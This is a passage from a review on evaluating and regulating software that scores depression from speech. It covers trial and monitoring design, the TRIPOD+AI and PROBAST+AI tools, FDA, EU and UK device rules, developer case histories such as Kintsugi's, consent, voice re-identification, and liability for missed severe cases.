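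A silent trial checks for failures that appear only in live use, such as poor phone lines or patients who say too little to score. Sadeghi and colleagues discarded 31 of 56 test recordings for poor sound, but only a live test can show how often that would happen in a particular clinic. If about 10% of conversations are unusable, a trial of 384 consecutive patients would estimate that rate with a margin of error of ±3 percentage points. Every patient also has a separate assessment, so the researchers can count the severely depressed people whom the software flagged and the clinicians missed. The researchers can hide the software's score from clinicians, but they must pass on any sign of suicidal thoughts from the separate assessment.

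A tool meant to track patients needs more data at this stage. Min and colleagues saw 24 recurrences in 212 pairs of visits. At that rate, a study would need about 550 pairs to collect 62 recurrences.

**A trial of effects on care** rules out an accurate score that helps nobody. Suppose the score changes treatment for one patient in four, and those patients end up 3 points better on the PHQ-9. The average benefit is then only 0.75 points. With a standard deviation of 6 points, each group needs

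2 × (2.8 × 6 / 0.75)² ≈ 1,000 patients

Clinicians who see scores for some patients may start treating the others differently, so randomising whole clinics is safer. With 20 patients per clinic and 5% of the variance lying between clinics, the required sample rises by a factor of 1.95, to about 3,900 patients across both groups. Randomising only flagged patients would be much cheaper, but it would miss harm to people who are wrongly reassured by a low score.

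**Monitoring** checks for a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, microphones and software change. If errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, 96 questionnaires give a margin of about ±1 point on the average error. The sample must include patients the model did not flag, or nobody will notice the cases it misses. Patients should fill in the questionnaire on the day of the recording, since later treatment could make a correct warning look false. A 2-point drift is enough reason to suspend scoring until someone finds the cause, because near the middle of the range each extra point made Lin's language-model raters flag about 13 more people in 100.

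Ng and colleagues recommend a framework called V3 to make these tests more rigorous. The first step, verification, checks that the equipment records speech properly. Analytical validation checks that the software measures what it is meant to measure, and clinical validation checks that the measurement reflects the patient's condition. Ng and colleagues also want developers to repeat the checks after deployment.

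### Reporting guidelines and risk-of-bias tools

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers on clinical prediction models. Authors must describe, for example, how they recruited participants, measured the outcome, chose the sample size, handled missing data and built the model. They must also say how they considered fairness and whether others can obtain the data and code. An extension for language models, TRIPOD-LLM, also covers the model version and prompt design. TRIPOD+AI covers how completely a paper reports a study, so a paper can meet every item and still describe a useless model.

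Reviewers judge the quality of the study itself with PROBAST+AI, published in 2025. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, grouped into four domains. Reviewers also use it to judge whether the study applies to the patients they have in mind. The table paraphrases the main questions and applies them to a typical study that trains a network on DAIC-WOZ transcripts, tries several designs and reports the best test result.

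| Domain | What reviewers consider | The typical transcript study | Likely judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and data | Do these people resemble the intended patients? | Volunteers talking to an animated interviewer | Poor applicability to a clinic |
| Predictors | Would the same information be available in use? | Manual transcripts, sometimes with the interviewer's follow-up questions | High concern if the interviewer's words are included |
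| Outcome | Did researchers determine it independently of the predictors? | Participants filled in the PHQ-8 before the interview | Low concern |
| Analysis | Were there enough people, did all of them count, and did the researchers check calibration and allow for overfitting? | About 50 test interviews, the best of several models, no calibration results | High risk of bias |

An evaluation is at high risk of bias overall if it is at high risk in any one domain. The typical study would therefore be rated at high risk because of its analysis, even though its questionnaire scores are independent of the interview. A study of structured clinical interviews might have a lower risk in the participants domain but a higher risk in the outcome domain if the rater scored the same answers that the model receives.

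Three other guidelines apply once clinicians start using a system. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small early studies in live care, where researchers report how clinicians used the advice, what went wrong and what changed as a result. For trials, SPIRIT-AI covers protocols and CONSORT-AI covers results (both 2020). A team testing a depression score in a trial would have to specify the software version, what happens to unusable recordings and how the score contributes to a decision, and would also have to analyse the score's errors.

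Psychiatric prediction models have done badly in reviews that used the older version of PROBAST. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* (Meehan, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) examined 308 models from 228 studies and rated 94.5% of the newly developed models at high risk of bias, mostly because of faults in the analysis. Only about a fifth of the models had been externally validated, and the reviewers found only one that had been formally assessed for clinical usefulness. *Evaluation of Risk of Bias in Neuroimaging-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) rated 83% of 555 models that use brain scans at high risk of bias.

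A model with a high risk of bias may still be accurate, but its published accuracy is a poor guide. Meehan and colleagues also ended their search in 2020, so it does not cover prompted language models. But the faults they found in the analyses recur in speech research.

### The United States

In the US, software that estimates depression severity from speech is a medical device if its maker intends it to help assess, monitor or diagnose patients. Gupta (2025), who helps run the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) team that reviews such tools, set out this position for the agency in *FDA Perspective*. The authorised examples on his slides were aids for assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and diagnosing autism in children. A device with no authorised equivalent may need De Novo review, in which the FDA sets conditions for the product.

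The evidence needed depends on what the maker claims the tool can do. For a tool that measures severity, Gupta's slides list accuracy, precision and stability over repeated measurements. A tool that tracks symptoms may need data showing that it reliably detects clinically meaningful changes over time. Those data would be harder to provide, because speech models have so far done little better than chance at detecting change within a person.

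In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical device rules. One condition is that clinicians can check the basis of a recommendation themselves. They can't check a score that a regression computed from hundreds of embedding values the way they can check the sum of a questionnaire's answers.

The FDA does not appear to have authorised any product that scores depression from speech. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker on a mental-health app's website, counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in September, none of them generative AI for a mental-health condition. That count does not rule out an authorised speech classifier, which need not be generative. But in January the American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* (2026) described voice analysis as "not yet ready for use in practice".

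Companies sell such tools anyway. For example, Canary Speech offers US clinicians software that screens for major depression from 40 seconds of conversation. Its product description (Canary Speech, 2026) lists compliance with a health-privacy law and certificates for information security and AI management under "Regulatory Approval", but none of these shows that the software screens for depression accurately.

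The rules may change. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not alter policy, and took comments until 19 October. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. For depression scores, that would work only if clinics kept collecting questionnaires to check the predicted scores against.

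### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law also treats software intended to diagnose, monitor or predict disease as a medical device. Under rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs approval from an independent assessor called a notified body. A score that delays care for a suicidal patient could contribute to a death, so a developer seeking class IIa would have to argue that the clinician's own assessment prevents this.

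The French company Callyope is seeking class IIa certification for software that analyses patients' speech for depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the certification as an aim of the company's EU-funded project. However, a company profile by Google describes a Callyope speech-analysis tool that clinicians already use to assess symptoms, and refers to the company's medical device. Some form of Callyope's speech analysis may therefore already be on the European market as a device, but the profile does not establish that an independent body has approved it for scoring depression.

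In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's *Digital Mental Health Technology* classes software as a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does enough processing. Indicating depression severity is a medical purpose, and any AI processing is enough. A digital PHQ-9 that only adds up the answers can fall outside the rules if user studies show that typical users can check the total themselves. Calling a product a wellbeing tool does not exempt it if its advertising suggests that people with depression should use it.

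Great Britain still classifies medical devices under older EU directives. Diagnostic software is class IIa if it allows a direct diagnosis, and may otherwise be class I, where the maker certifies its own product. The same speech tool could therefore need outside approval in Northern Ireland, where the newer EU rules apply, but not in England. The class depends heavily on how the maker describes the tool's purpose, because "supports a clinician's assessment" is a weaker claim than "diagnoses depression".

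The MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, are still working out what evidence to require. On 23 November 2026 they opened a testing programme for mental-health AI (MHRA, *AI Airlock*). Applications close on 22 January 2027, and taking part does not waive any device requirement (Business Quarter, *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme*, 2026). A national standard on clinical evidence for these products, covering control groups, samples and follow-up, was open for comments in June (MHRA newsletter, 2026).

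### Developers that tried

Kintsugi, a US start-up, came closest to an FDA decision on detecting depression from voice. Its software analysed the sound of 20 seconds of speech, not the words, and the company tested it against a structured diagnostic interview. In November 2025 its chief executive, Grace Chang, told an FDA advisory committee that a De Novo submission was on the way and complained of long regulatory cycles and unclear payment, according to the meeting summary, FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025).

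Kintsugi had closed its commercial operations by mid-February 2026. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang writes that the company had spent $30 million and was releasing its research and technology to the public. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, says the regulatory work took four years and cost $16 million, and that Kintsugi never filed. The company's own slides refer to "its FDA De Novo submission", so accounts differ on how far it got. The closure shows how hard it is to pay for this evidence, but it does not show that the software failed a test of accuracy.

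Other companies are still trying. thymia, which also analyses voice, was seeking medical-device approvals in April, according to its partner Speechmatics (2026).

South Korea's regulator approved ACRYL-D01 in December 2024. It was the first software approved in the country for detecting depression, according to the Asia Business Daily's *First Domestic Approval of AI Medical Device Assisting in Depression Diagnosis*. ACRYL-D01 analyses records of interviews between clinicians and patients. It is the authorised product most similar to the models in this field, but it gives psychiatrists a probability of depression and not a severity score. Interviews with a psychiatrist tend to cover symptoms directly, so its accuracy may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

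Regulated tools are scarce across mental healthcare, not just for speech. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support tools for mental healthcare*, Kleine, Kokje and colleagues searched for regulated AI products that support clinicians' decisions and found that only seven of 84 candidates met their criteria.

### Consent to being scored

A patient who agrees to a recording has not necessarily agreed to a depression assessment. Kintsugi told the FDA committee that its software would run in the background of a call, "invisible to the patient". Canary Speech instructs clinicians to obtain informed consent to the recording and to its use for an assessment. Patients should also know who will see the score, what a high score will lead to, and whether the company will train its models on their speech. Patients who refuse should not lose any care.

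Consent is the requirement hardest to reconcile with the main argument for passive scoring, which is that it reaches people who do not fill in forms. Some of these people forget or are too ill, and might welcome having their speech scored. Others leave the form blank because they do not want an insurer or employer to know how they feel, and scoring their calls would override that choice. A clinic can ask for consent once, at enrolment, and let people turn the scoring off later.

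### Re-identification from voice and transcripts

A recording is hard to make anonymous because the voice identifies the speaker. US health-privacy rules list voice prints among the details that an organisation must remove to de-identify records under the standard checklist. Storing embeddings of the sound instead does not solve the problem, since Yeh and colleagues' network identified the speaker among DAIC-WOZ participants 91% of the time.

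The content of a transcript is more likely to identify a patient than its style. The best model that Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.71 for telling whether two transcripts came from the same person. If someone used it to look for a speaker among 1,000 other people, about 290 of them would on average match better than the actual speaker. But a patient who mentions a rare job, a small town and a recent divorce may be easy to identify even after software has removed every name.

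Deleting the audio after transcription protects patients' privacy, but it prevents anyone from checking whether transcription errors lowered the severity scores of people with a particular accent. A clinic could keep recordings from a small sample of patients who consent, with tighter access controls, and delete the rest.

### Who answers for a missed severe case

Developers usually assign responsibility to the clinician. Canary Speech, for example, states that clinicians are responsible for the diagnosis. This is reasonable when the software flags someone, because the clinician can ask more questions. But if a severely depressed patient gets a low score, nothing prompts a review, so the clinician may have no chance to correct the error.

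The FDA's advisers did not settle who would be responsible if a tool caused harm. At their November 2025 meeting, one committee member, Dr Clarkson, asked whether it would be developers, clinicians or patients, and said that accountability remained poorly defined. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who develops a therapy chatbot, thought developers should be primarily accountable when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health-technology company Verily said the organisations using the software usually bear the liability, because technology companies have no equivalent of malpractice arrangements. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that companies might use FDA authorisation to defend themselves against claims by injured patients.

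Whoever sets the cut-off decides how many severe cases the software will miss. At a sensitivity of 72%, it misses 28 of every 100. The clinic should therefore name the person who accepts that miss rate, and record each patient's score, cut-off and software version so that investigators can find out why the software missed a case. In the UK, people can report concerns about mental-health technologies to the Yellow Card scheme, as the MHRA noted in its June newsletter.

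A low predicted score should never lead a clinic to skip a safety check it would otherwise make. The PHQ-8 has no question about suicidal thoughts, so even a perfect prediction of its total could be low for a patient who is thinking about suicide.
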